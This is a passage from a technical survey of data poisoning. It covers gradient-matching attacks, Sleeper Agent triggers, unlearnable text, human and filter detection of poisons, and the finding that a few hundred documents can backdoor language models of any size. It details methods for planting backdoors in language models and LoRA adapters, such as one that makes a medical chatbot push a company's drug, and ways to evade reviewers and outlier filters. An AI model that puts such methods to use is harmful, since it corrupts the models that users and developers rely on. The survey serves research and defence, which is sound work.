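where $g_t$ is the gradient from the mislabelled suitcase and $g_p(\Delta)$ is the sum of the gradients from the poisons with their correct labels. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so $B$ is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. The formula ignores the lengths of the gradients because these vary enormously over the course of training.

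The attacker needs one network trained on clean data and keeps its parameters fixed. The attacker takes pictures from the class "safe", adds random changes within the budget, and repeatedly adjusts the changes to lower $B$, clipping them to ±ε each time. Each adjustment uses only the poisons, so the amount of computation hardly depends on the size of the full dataset.

Geiping and colleagues prove that the attack can work even though the victim trains normally. If the angle between the training gradient and the attacker's gradient is below 90 degrees and the training steps are small enough, each step also lowers the attacker's loss. "Small enough" means

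$$\alpha C < \cos\gamma\;\frac{\|\nabla L_{adv}\|}{\|\nabla L\|}$$

where α is the step size, C limits how quickly the gradient of the attacker's loss can change, γ is the angle, and the two norms are the lengths of the attacker's gradient and the training gradient. (The proposition as printed has the ratio of lengths upside down, but the proof has it this way round.) The weak point is the assumption about the angle. It has to hold for all the parameters the victim's network passes through, whereas the attacker arranges it for only one set. In the experiments, the average angle did stay below 90 degrees throughout training on poisoned data.

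On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images poisoned and ε = 16, the attack fooled newly trained networks 90% of the time, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison and 1.25% for the feature collision attack of *Poison Frogs*. Each figure covers ten random targets and eight victim networks per target. The random cropping and flipping that victims already use in training cut the success of a simpler version from 100% to 32.5%. Success recovered to about 91% only when the attacker applied similar random crops and flips while designing the poisons.

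The attack succeeded less often with the smaller budget and against unfamiliar networks. On a public benchmark with ε = 8, again with 1% of the pictures poisoned, it succeeded in 45% of 100 trials when the victim used the same architecture as the attacker, ResNet-18. The rate was 36% on the similar MobileNet-V2 and 8% on VGG11, an older design. Four earlier attacks scored between 0% and 4%. Designing the poisons on a mixture of all three architectures raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%, but this requires the attacker to include the victim's architecture among the guesses.

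Geiping and colleagues also attacked networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, which no earlier poisoning method had done successfully. With a budget of ε = 8 and 0.05% of the pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded on eight of ten targets (80%), each tested on one victim network. With so few tests, the true success rate could easily be 50% or 95%. When they uploaded a poisoned ImageNet to Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models without revealing how, they needed ε = 32. The attacker's label was the service's top answer in one of five runs and among its top five answers in all of them.

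### A trigger that never appears in the training data

*Witches' Brew* changes the network's answer for one picture chosen in advance. *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) adapts gradient matching to plant a backdoor, so that the attacker can later put a small colourful patch on any picture of, for example, a dog and make the network call it a cat. The patch does not appear in any training picture, so a reviewer could look through the whole dataset without seeing it. The attacker computes the average gradient for many dog pictures that have the patch and the label "cat", rather than the gradient for one mislabelled target. The attacker then alters correctly labelled pictures of cats, within the budget, until their combined gradient points the same way.

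Gradient matching alone worked poorly for this purpose, with a success rate of 34% in ablation tests on CIFAR-10 with the patch in random positions. Souri and colleagues improved it by poisoning the pictures with the largest gradients, which have the most influence on training, and by periodically retraining the attacker's own network on the poisons made so far, so that it came to resemble the victim's. With both changes, the success rate reached 85%, while clean accuracy fell only from 92.3% to 92.2%.

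These results came from 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set, at ε = 16/255. Souri and colleagues also varied the budget and the number of poisons separately, with the same architecture for attacker and victim:

| Budget, with 500 poisons | Attack success | Number of poisons, at 16/255 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 85.3% | 500 | 85.3% |
| 14/255 | 78.0% | 400 | 81.4% |
| 12/255 | 63.3% | 250 | 72.5% |
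| 10/255 | 55.8% | 100 | 49.8% |
| 8/255 | 37.3% | 50 | 24.7% |

Halving the budget hurt the attack more than removing four fifths of the poisons. The standard errors are between 4 and 9 points, so neighbouring rows may not really differ, but the overall trend is clear. Similarly, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained more than 11,000 backdoored networks for *SoK* and found that, for visible triggers, trigger size mattered more than the poison rate (which they confusingly call ε). Their attacks used wrong labels and victims who fine-tuned pretrained networks, so the agreement is only suggestive.

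Changes of 16/255 may be visible, so Souri and colleagues tested smaller budgets. They cite earlier work in which people picked out poisoned pictures quite well.

Sleeper Agent also does worse against an unknown architecture. Poisons designed on a single ResNet-18 succeeded about 30% of the time on other networks, while those designed on several architectures, but not the victim's, averaged 54%. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of the images poisoned at 16/255, the success rate was 44% for one architecture and 41% for another, even though the attacker knew the victim's architecture. Souri and colleagues report that results vary widely between pairs of classes.

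The Sleeper Agent paper compared its method with the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues, which normally uses a visible patch. For the comparison, that attack's changes were made faint enough to fit within 16/255. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, its average success rate was 3.7%, against 80% for Sleeper Agent, which is much more elaborate. Clean-label poisons usually have to come from the target class, but Sleeper Agent can also use poisons drawn from every class. Its success rate was then 42% with 1% of the pictures poisoned and 67% with 3%.

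Both attacks now serve more as reference points than as the state of the art. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) reports a rerun of *Witches' Brew* on CIFAR-10 that succeeded in 35 of 100 tests, closer to the benchmark figure than to the headline 90%. Gradient matching is still in use, for example in the sunglasses attacks by Dao and colleagues. Yang and colleagues class it as a learning-based method, meaning that the attacker trains or borrows a model to design the poisons, and note that most high-performing clean-label attacks are of this kind. Their own *Checkerboard* attack needs no such model, but unlike Sleeper Agent it places the trigger in the training pictures, where the same faint pattern appears in every poison.

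### What compression and noise remove

Small changes are also fragile. Saving a photograph as a JPEG discards fine detail that people are unlikely to notice, and invisible triggers often consist of such detail. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, blurred, compressed and added noise to triggered pictures before showing them to backdoored networks. Compression and noise could make almost all the invisible triggers ineffective.

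Some of these distortions were severe. The JPEG quality settings ran from 1 to 30, on a scale that normally goes up to 100, and the strongest noise had a standard deviation of 28, well above a budget of 16. Wang and colleagues also distorted only the test pictures, so their results concern whether a trigger still activates a backdoor the network has already learned, not whether compressing a training set would remove poisons from it. An attacker who uses faint changes in training and a clearly visible patch afterwards, as in Sleeper Agent, avoids most of this problem.

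Printing and photographing an image is a harsher test of its trigger. Wang and colleagues printed triggered pictures of dogs, photographed the prints and tested the networks on the photographs. The success rate of SSBA, an invisible trigger, fell from 99% to zero. The plainly visible BadNets patch also fell to zero, so visibility alone does not make a trigger robust. They attribute the patch's failure to repetition, because a network trained only on the same patch in the same form learns to respond only to that form.

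Their alternative is a visible object that belongs in the scene, such as a red flower next to a dog. A language model suggests objects that suit the dataset, an image generator adds one to each picture, and a third model checks that the result looks natural. Because the flower looks slightly different each time, the network learns to respond to flowers in general. This trigger succeeded on 97.6% of the rephotographed prints, although there were probably only about 42 of them, judging by the percentages. The rate was 65% with real flowers in front of the camera.

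Wang and colleagues judge a trigger by whether it suits the scene, because reviewers never have the original picture for comparison. By that standard, ε is the wrong measure, since a flower may change thousands of pixels by 100 or more without arousing suspicion. The attack gives up other kinds of stealth, though. The poisons carry wrong labels, such as "Maltese dog" on a picture of another breed, and they made up at least 5% of the training set in the dog experiments. The object also has to suit the pictures. When the generator added a red flower to a lorry in a dataset of animals and vehicles, the result often looked unrealistic.

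This approach does not require wrong labels. Yang and colleagues mention an attack called BAAT, which uses image-editing models to add a meaningful attribute to each picture while keeping the correct label.

### Making data useless for training

Sometimes the owner of the data alters it. Photographers and writers who publish online may want people to enjoy their work without letting companies train models on it. Unlearnable examples are data with small changes that make them nearly useless for training. Making them is in effect an availability attack, and it needs input stealth because the changes must not spoil the work for its audience.

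The original method, which Huang and colleagues introduced for images in 2021, chooses changes that make the training loss small. For example, all the cat pictures might contain a similar faint pattern, which the network can use to classify them without learning what a cat looks like. Clean pictures don't have this pattern, so the network classifies them poorly.

This generally works only if the owner alters most of the training set. An example that the network already classifies confidently has a gradient close to zero, as in the word-counting classifier above, so the network learns very little from it. If half the pictures are unlearnable, the network learns much as if it had only the other half, which is often enough for good accuracy when the dataset is large. Souri and colleagues note that availability attacks on deep networks often alter the entire training set, which they call unrealistic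 in many poisoning settings. Altering the entire set is more realistic for a company releasing its own dataset than for one photographer among millions.

### Text has no pixel values

A pixel's value can change from 120 to 121 without anyone noticing, but no word differs from "safe" by a similarly small amount. Some attacks on text instead limit the number of edits, for instance by allowing a fixed number of replaced words. This is the closest equivalent to ε, but a poor one, because replacing a word with nonsense counts the same as replacing it with a synonym.

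Researchers therefore limit how much the meaning and fluency of the whole text can change. *TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets both limits in a method for making text unlearnable. A language model rewrites the question in each question–answer pair and leaves the answer unchanged. To check meaning, a second model, SBERT, turns the original and rewritten pairs into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity between the lists must average at least 0.9 across a batch. Fluency is measured by perplexity, which is low when a language model can easily predict each next word. The original's perplexity divided by the rewrite's, capped at 1, must also average at least 0.9.

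Both limits are less strict than they seem. The similarity score covers the question and answer together, and the answer never changes, so a long answer can keep the score high even when the question's meaning has drifted. The fluency limit penalises only text that is harder to predict than the original. The rewritten text had an average perplexity of 11.4, against 17.8 for the originals, so a checker might detect it by looking for unusually predictable text.

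Each measure also misses problems that the other detects. When Zhao and colleagues removed the limit on changes in meaning, similarity fell from 0.96 to 0.48, while the text became even more predictable. An older method that replaces individual words scored 0.97 for similarity, higher than TextCloak, but a panel of three people and three language models rated its fluency 2.0 out of 3, compared with 2.9 for TextCloak.

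To train its rewriting model, TextCloak has it produce several versions of a batch of questions, then trains a copy of another language model on each version. A version earns a higher reward the worse its copy answers clean questions, minus a penalty for breaking either limit. Removing the limits weakened the protection. Models trained on the rewritten text scored 42.7% on a set of science questions with both limits in place, and 73.0% without the limit on meaning. In the optimisation problem at the start, a stealth requirement can never help the attacker because the attacker is assumed to find the best possible poisons. TextCloak's search was imperfect, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the limits kept it from exploiting flaws in the reward.

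Across six datasets, training on the rewritten text lowered the average score of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, from 69.4% to 51.7%. Adapted versions of earlier methods lowered it by less than 3 points. Two datasets account for three quarters of TextCloak's effect. The score fell from 91.9% to 37.7% on the science questions and from 67.3% to 41.2% on a medical exam, but it fell only 4 points on a set of mathematics problems. Results on other models were also uneven. Mistral-7B, for example, lost just 1.3 points on a reading-comprehension test.

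TextCloak appears to be an exception to the rule that unlearnable examples must make up most of the data. Zhao and colleagues mixed the rewritten science questions with clean questions from a similar dataset, so that only 20% of the mixture was protected. The score still fell from 91.2% to 40.8%, and on the medical questions it fell from 62.7% to 32.0%. The likely reason is that TextCloak also damages abilities the model already has, and clean examples can't repair that damage as easily as they can teach what the model failed to learn from the protected text. Qwen3-8B answered 78.7% of the science questions correctly before any fine-tuning, so training on the protected text made it worse at a task it could already do.

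These mixing tests used 1,000 examples from each of the two datasets on which TextCloak works best, so they may overstate what a writer could achieve by protecting a small share of a larger collection. Trainers also have countermeasures. The most effective one Zhao and colleagues tried was adversarial training, which makes a model less sensitive to small changes in its input.

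## Passing review by people

Perturbation budgets and similarity scores are proxies for whether a person looking at the data would notice something wrong. To stop an attack, a reviewer has to come across a poison and recognise it. Tests on volunteers measure only recognition, because researchers show every participant a poison. Whether a reviewer would come across one depends on the number of poisons, the size of the dataset and how much of it anybody reads.

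### With and without the original picture

In *Hide and Seek*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether published attacks on image classifiers are as invisible as their inventors claim. They implemented 20 attacks, in 23 versions, on six image datasets. Computer-science students at three institutions then completed 1,526 questionnaires of about 20 questions each, giving 30,369 judgements.

The study used three kinds of questionnaire, with about 500 responses to each. Some students saw each altered picture beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. Others saw three clean pictures from the same dataset, then judged single pictures as benign or suspicious. The rest judged single pictures without any reference pictures. All three groups also saw some unaltered pictures, which shows how often they raised false alarms.

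| What the students could compare with | Altered pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The original of each picture | 75.9% | 5.2% |
| Three clean pictures from the same dataset | 62.2% | 12.5% |
| Nothing | 67.9% | 23.7% |

Few reviewers have the originals, so the middle row is probably the best guide to what a dataset's curator would notice. Students without reference pictures caught more of the altered pictures than students with references did, and Liu and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar reviewers are not easier to fool. But the students without references also flagged nearly twice as many clean pictures, so they seem to have been more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart. They flagged altered pictures at a rate 44 points higher than clean ones, compared with 50 points for the students with references.

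These averages include ten evasion attacks, which alter the pictures given to a finished model and never touch a training set. Their changes were harder to see. Students with reference pictures flagged 49% of the noise-based evasion pictures, against 89% of those with a visible patch such as the one in BadNets. Backdoor triggers made of faint noise fell in between, at 70% to 80% across the three questionnaires. Liu and colleagues explain that a network has to learn such a trigger as a strong feature, so attackers add more noise than an evasion attack needs. They also found the clean-label attacks they tested easy to detect, with or without reference pictures.

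They judge that a change of 8 per pixel value over the whole picture is already too strong to go unnoticed. This is a problem for gradient-matching attacks, since Sleeper Agent's success fell by more than half when it was limited to changes of that size. The study may slightly overstate how visible the changes are in small pictures, because the questionnaires showed them at four times their original size, which makes noise easier to see.

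Some attacks passed anyway. Only 17.8% of students with reference pictures and 32.6% of those without flagged WaNet, which warps the whole picture slightly. These rates are just 5 and 9 percentage points above the false alarm rates on clean pictures. An attack that applies an Instagram filter was flagged by 98.6% of students who could see the original, but by only 33% to 39% of those who could not. The filter changes nearly every pixel by a large amount, but the result looks like an ordinary edited photograph. Wang and colleagues relied on the same effect when they put a red flower next to a dog.

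Similarity scores predict detection much better when the reviewer has the original. The rank correlation between PSNR, one such score, and the detection rate was −0.82 with originals and −0.48 with no reference. *Sneaky Spikes* (Abad, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar mismatch for recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness. Simple square triggers scored 98.5% on SSIM, another similarity score, although the researchers describe such triggers as easily visible to a person.

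Poisoned pictures are also somewhat easier to hide in a dataset whose clean pictures already look odd. On ImageNet, students flagged fewer than 5.5% of the clean photographs in all three questionnaires. On MNIST-M, which pastes handwritten digits onto patches of photographs, they flagged 30% of the clean pictures with references and 49% without.

False alarms become a serious problem when poisons are rare. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are poisons and a reviewer performs like the students with references, the reviewer will flag about 62 poisons and 1,230 clean pictures, so only one flagged picture in 21 is a poison. The repeated pattern might still reveal the attack, as it probably would in the filtering test by Turner and colleagues, but the reviewer has to notice it among all the flagged pictures.

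Liu and colleagues first tried the side-by-side questionnaire on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and paid $0.50 for each of 200 questionnaires. The workers called about half of the identical pairs different, and about half of the completely different pairs as well, which is no better than guessing. A developer who pays that rate for data review may get equally unreliable answers.

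### Picking one out of five

Newer attacks can be harder for people to notice. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers developers who have few pictures and use an image generator to produce more. The attack, InvLBA, plants the trigger in the generator's internal representation of a picture, and the generator then turns this into a finished image with a correct label.

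In one study, researchers assembled 200 groups of pictures for each of three datasets, each group with four clean pictures and one poisoned picture. They told 20 participants what backdoor triggers typically look like and asked them to find the poisoned picture in each group. The participants chose wrongly 80.2% of the time, no better than random guessing, which would be wrong 80% of the time.

Twenty people is a small sample, but if each judged every group, they made 12,000 choices, enough to detect an ability even one or two percentage points better than guessing. It is harder to tell whether other people, or the same people with practice, would do better. The briefing covered triggers in general, but InvLBA uses one fixed trigger for all its poisons, which made up 20% of the target class. A reviewer who had several confirmed examples might therefore learn what to look for.

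Xiang and colleagues tested their own attack, so they had an interest in the result, and they chose the trigger strength, the pictures and the instructions. WaNet's inventors also ran their own human test, and Xiang and colleagues copied their protocol. Liu and colleagues later confirmed independently that WaNet was among the hardest attacks to see, but students who had the original pictures for comparison still flagged 28.5% of WaNet's pictures, more than five times the false-alarm rate. How hard WaNet is to spot therefore depends on what information the reviewer has. These studies include no comparable independent test of InvLBA.

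Older attacks seem to have become less effective when their changes were made invisible. Xiang and colleagues tuned several earlier clean-label methods to be invisible, and the best of them averaged 25% success over six small datasets. Their own attack, InvLBA, averaged 72%, ranging from 98% on a reduced CIFAR-10 to 40% on a dataset of 196 car models. The real gap could be smaller, because researchers may not get the best results when they tune rival methods.

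In text, an awkward sentence can reveal a trigger, as a visible patch can in an image. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) plant backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share online to adapt a language model to a task. For each of four backdoors, they asked 34 students, 18 of them computer-science graduates, to pick the triggered text out of five by how natural it sounded.

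Two of the backdoors used a fixed sentence as the trigger. One sentence fitted its surroundings so badly that 97.1% of the students (33 of 34) picked the right text. After Chen and colleagues reworded it to suit the context, 44.1% did, more than twice the 20% expected from guessing. The attack's success rate fell only slightly, from 82.0% to 79.7%. Rewording the other sentence reduced detection to 23.5% (8 of 34).

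The other two backdoors are triggered by a topic. One makes a medical chatbot recommend a particular company's drug whenever a question involves a basketball player. Students found these texts less often than would be expected from guessing. With 34 choices, a guesser gets about seven right on average and could easily get anywhere from three to eleven, so the results don't show whether students had a weak ability to spot the texts or none.

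The students also had little to find, because they saw only the inputs, and a question about a basketball injury is ordinary. Someone reviewing such examples in a training set would read the answers too, and might wonder why the same drug kept coming up. Chen and colleagues did not need to test this, because their attacker publishes a finished adapter and nobody reviews its training data. Their results are better evidence of whether dataset reviewers would notice clumsy wording than of whether the topics would make them suspicious.

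In both five-way tests, the participants knew that one item in every group was bad. A reviewer of real data has no such guarantee, and may accept an item that a participant would have picked only because the others looked less suspicious. But a specialist can zoom in, compare hundreds of examples and ask colleagues. The tests probably overstate how much a tired reviewer of mostly clean data would catch, and understate how much an investigator could find after a tip.

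### The chance that a reviewer sees a poison

Suppose that a dataset has $n$ documents, of which $m$ are poisons, and that a reviewer reads $k$ documents chosen at random. To begin with, assume that the reviewer recognises every poison. A randomly chosen document is clean with probability $1-m/n$, so all $k$ are clean with probability $(1-m/n)^k$. The chance of finding at least one poison is therefore

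$$P = 1-\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^k \approx 1-e^{-km/n}$$

The approximation works because $1-x$ is close to $e^{-x}$ when $x$ is small. The formula ignores that a reviewer would not read the same document twice, but this matters only if the reviewer reads a sizeable part of the dataset.

Take an invented collection of a billion web documents with 250 poisons, and a team that reads 10,000 of them. Then $km/n$ is 0.0025, and the team has about a 0.25% chance of finding a poison. If 400 teams did the same, one of them would probably succeed. For an even chance, $e^{-km/n}$ has to equal one half, which gives

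$$k = \frac{n\ln 2}{m} \approx 0.693\times\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{250} \approx 2.8\text{ million}$$

At a minute per document, that is about 46,000 hours, or 23 years of full-time work for one person.

The necessary amount of reading depends only on the ratio of $n$ to $m$, in other words on the poison rate. For attacks from the earlier sections, the same formula gives much smaller numbers:

| Attack | Poisons in the training set | Examples to read for an even chance | For a 95% chance |
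|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning (Wan and colleagues) | 100 of about 5,000 | 35 | 150 |
| Sleeper Agent on CIFAR-10 | 500 of 50,000 | 69 | 300 |
| BadNets on CIFAR-10, as reproduced by Turner and colleagues | 75 of 50,000 | 460 | 2,000 |
| Checkerboard on CIFAR-10 | 20 of 50,000 | 1,700 | 7,500 |
| Invented web collection | 250 of 1 billion | 2.8 million | 12 million |

In the study by Liu and colleagues, students who had reference pictures took a median of 66 seconds for 20 pictures, or 3.3 seconds each. At that pace, a reviewer would have an even chance of seeing a Sleeper Agent poison in less than four minutes, and a Checkerboard poison in about an hour and a half. On datasets of this size, a poison therefore has to pass visual inspection, which is what the user studies test.

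If the reviewer recognises only a share $d$ of the poisons, $dm$ replaces $m$ in the formula. A reviewer who recognises half of them has to read twice as much, 5.5 million documents in the invented collection, so disguising poisons this well helps the attacker as much as halving the number of poisons. False alarms add to the work. If the reviewer wrongly flags one clean document in a hundred, reading 2.8 million documents produces about 28,000 false alarms and, on average, fewer than one poison.

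A filter that ranks suspicious examples first can save reviewers a great deal of work. The loss filter that Turner and colleagues tested found about 33 times as many poisons as a random draw of the same size. The same improvement on the invented collection would cut the reading from 2.8 million documents to about 84,000, which a large company could afford. But their filter worked because wrong labels stand out, and if an attacker evades the filter, the reviewer has to read at random again.

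### A few hundred poisons at any size

In the invented case, 250 poisons are enough to do harm among a billion documents. Until recently, researchers usually assumed that an attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the documents. If that were 0.1%, as in one earlier study of pretraining (the long first stage of training a language model, mostly on web text), sampling would be an effective defence for a dataset of any size. A reviewer who recognised the poisons would need to read only about 700 documents for an even chance of finding one, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance.

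In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size was trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, which is considered an efficient amount, and the two smaller sizes were also trained on half and on double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisons at random through the data and ran every combination three times.

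The attack was a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, followed by the trigger and then random text. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough for both. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

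How much a reviewer has to read depends on those percentages. If every document were as long as a poison, about 1,680 tokens, the reviewer would need to read about 20,000 documents for a 50% chance of finding a poison in the smallest model's data, and about 430,000 in the largest model's. The attacker does the same amount of work in both cases. Under the old assumption of 0.1%, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 such documents in the largest model's data.

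Souly and colleagues found much the same with other behaviours. They resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended largely on the number of poisons the model had seen, even though the poison rate ranged from 0.1% to 5%. They also poisoned fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo the same switch to German, success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisons, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. An equation they fitted to the fine-tuning results suggests that the number of poisons needed barely grows with the dataset's size, rising only with the logarithm of its logarithm. They warn that slightly different data or assumptions could yield another equation.

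Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones, such as harmful actions by a model that uses tools, would need more poisons. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters. They also did not test whether the backdoors survive the full safety training that a commercial model receives. In a simplified version of that training, they gave poisoned models correct examples, which were German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%, and for the 6.9-billion-parameter model, 2,000 cut it almost to zero. More training on clean text also slowly weakened the backdoor. In other work they cite, backdoors that produce gibberish outlasted later training, but those that unlock harmful answers mostly did not.

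None of these experiments required the poisons to look innocent. Souly and colleagues let their attacker write anything, as long as the finished model behaved normally without the trigger. A person who opened one of the gibberish documents would notice something wrong, but might mistake random characters at the end of a web page for a technical fault. Disguised poisons could well be less efficient, as clean-label poisons were in Wan and colleagues' experiments. But even if the attacker needed ten times as many, the reviewer of the invented collection would have to read about 280,000 documents for a 50% chance of finding one.

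Random human review of pretraining data hardly limits an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents, and it gives that attacker little reason to disguise them. Review can matter more for fine-tuning data. If 90 poisons are enough for sets of both 1,000 and 100,000 examples, a reviewer sampling at random has an even chance of seeing one after 8 examples in the smaller set and after about 770 in the larger. One person can read all 1,000 examples in a couple of working days, so an attacker who expects that has to write poisons that a careful reader would accept. For web-scale data, only automatic checks can slow the attacker down, because software can process every document.

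## Passing filters that remove outliers

Defenders usually sanitize training data by deleting outliers, the examples that look unlike the rest. They assume that a poison must differ from clean data to change the model much, so deleting the strangest examples should remove the most harmful poisons.

A filter of this kind works on features, the numbers that describe an example, such as the pixel values of a picture or the number of times each word occurs in an email. It gives every example a score for strangeness and removes those with the highest scores. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five scoring rules:

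| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| Centre distance | Examples far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Examples far from their class average, measured only along the line that joins the two class averages |
| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| Subspace | Examples that lie outside the few directions in which most of the data vary |
| Nearest neighbours | Examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away |

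### A feasible set on a sheet of paper

Suppose that every example has just two features, so that each is a point on a sheet of paper. The clean positive examples all lie within a distance of 1 from the point (2, 0), and the clean negative ones within 1 of (−2, 0). A linear classifier multiplies the features $x$ by weights θ and answers "positive" if the sum is above zero. The weights θ = (1, 0) get every clean example right. Training minimises the hinge loss

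$$\ell(\theta;x,y)=\max(0,\;1-y\,\theta\cdot x)$$

where the label $y$ is +1 or −1. The loss is zero when the model is right by a comfortable margin, and at least 1 when it is wrong.

Without a filter, an attacker can add a point at (−1000, 0) and label it positive, which gives it a loss of 1,001. Any example with nonzero loss moves the weights during training by an amount proportional to its distance from the origin. This point is 1,000 from the origin, so it moves them about 500 times as far as a typical clean point with nonzero loss, which is about 2 from the origin. Steinhardt and colleagues note that a single poisoned point can sometimes change an unprotected model arbitrarily.

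Now suppose the defender deletes every point more than 3 units from the centre of its class. The feasible set for positive labels is then a disc of radius 3 around (2, 0). Against the weights (1, 0), the worst point the attacker can choose is (−1, 0), with a loss of 2, and no point in the disc has a pull stronger than 3.

Adding a slab filter to this one leaves only a vertical strip of the disc. If the slab filter allows a horizontal distance of 1.5 from the centre, positive examples must have a first feature between 0.5 and 3.5, and the highest possible loss falls to 0.5. Every positive poison in the strip now pushes the first weight up, as a clean positive example would, and so does every negative poison in the strip on the other side. The attacker can still tilt the boundary between the classes by choosing points near the top or bottom of the strip, but can't reverse it.

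### An upper bound on the damage

Steinhardt and colleagues turned this picture into a method for calculating the worst case. Let $q$ be the number of poisons per clean example and $n$ the number of clean examples. Training finds the weights $\hat\theta$ with the lowest total loss on the clean data and the poisons together, so no other weights can have a lower total. The loss on the clean data alone is at most that total, because the poisons' loss is never negative. Therefore, for any weights θ at all,

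$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;q\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

where $F$ is the feasible set. In the example, the weights (1, 0) have no loss on the clean data. With 3 poisons per 100 clean examples, the right-hand side is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06 with the disc alone and 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015 with the strip as well. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, so the attacker can make the model misclassify at most 6% or 1.5% of the clean examples, however the poisons are arranged. Without any filter, the bound is useless, since the poison at (−1000, 0) alone would raise it to 30.

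Steinhardt and colleagues get the tightest bound by searching for the weights that minimize the right-hand side. Their algorithm finds the feasible point with the highest loss under the current weights, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the clean data and on that point, and repeats until it has picked as many points as the attacker is allowed to add. These points form a real attack, so the defender gets both an upper bound on the damage and an example of damage that is certainly possible. When the attack does as much damage as the bound allows, no stronger attack exists.

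The guarantee requires that the model make about as many errors on new data as on its training data, and that the filter not delete clean examples that matter. The loss must also be convex, so that training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. This condition covers linear classifiers but excludes neural networks. The defender needs the clean data to compute the bound, which makes it a tool for choosing a filter in advance.

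Steinhardt and colleagues first tested a slab and centre-distance filter that used the true class centres, which gave the defender an unrealistic advantage. On images of the digits 1 and 7, and on the dog and fish images that Shafahi and colleagues also used, none of the attacks they tried raised the test error above 4%, even with 30 poisons for every 100 clean examples. The certified ceilings were 7% and 10%. On IMDB film reviews, however, 3 poisons per 100 clean examples raised the error from 12% to 23%.

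The reviews are easier to attack because they have 89,527 features, one for each word, and most are irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film. If an ordinary review differs from the class average by one occurrence in each of 100 words, its distance from the average is 10. The filter has to allow such distances to keep ordinary reviews, but the attacker can then add reviews that are just as far from the average and differ only in words that matter. The digits have fewer features and their classes are far apart, so the same rule tightly restricts the attacker. How much an outlier filter limits the attacker therefore depends heavily on the dataset.

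For text, the bound was also much higher than the damage any attack achieved. Word counts have to be whole numbers, which makes the strongest attack harder to find, so the true worst case lies somewhere between the two.

### When the poisons help to set the filter

A real defender has to estimate the class centres from data that include the poisons. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the attacker puts all the poisons on one spot directly above the positive centre, and the two classes are equally large. With 30 poisons per 100 clean examples, the poisons make up 37.5% of the positive class and pull its average towards themselves. They can then sit 4.8 from the true centre and still be only 3 from the estimated one. The line between the estimated centres turns by about 24 degrees, and the slab turns with it. With 3 poisons per 100, the limit on their distance from the true centre grows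 only from 3 to about 3.2, and the line turns by less than 3 degrees.

Steinhardt and colleagues found the same pattern on real data. With 30 poisons per 100, error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. At 5 per 100 or fewer, they could still certify both datasets as safe. A defender with some trustworthy data can avoid the problem. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019), for example, assumes the defender sets the filter using an initial clean sample that the attacker cannot change.

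Koh and colleagues let the attacker add up to 3 poisons per 100 clean examples and let each filter delete 5% of each class. On a set of 4,137 Enron emails, labeled as spam or legitimate, the attacker added about 124 poisons and each filter deleted about 213 emails. The error still rose from about 3% to 24%.

| Dataset | Clean training examples | Features | Test error without poisons | Test error with 3 poisons per 100, after filtering |
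|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Hardly changed |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron emails | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

These results are against the best of the five filters, each run on its own. The IMDB figure is higher than the 23% in the earlier work. The defender no longer knew the true centres, which helps the attacker a little at this poison rate. The attack had also improved, and the filters removed less data than in the earlier work, where Steinhardt and colleagues had suggested removing up to 30%.

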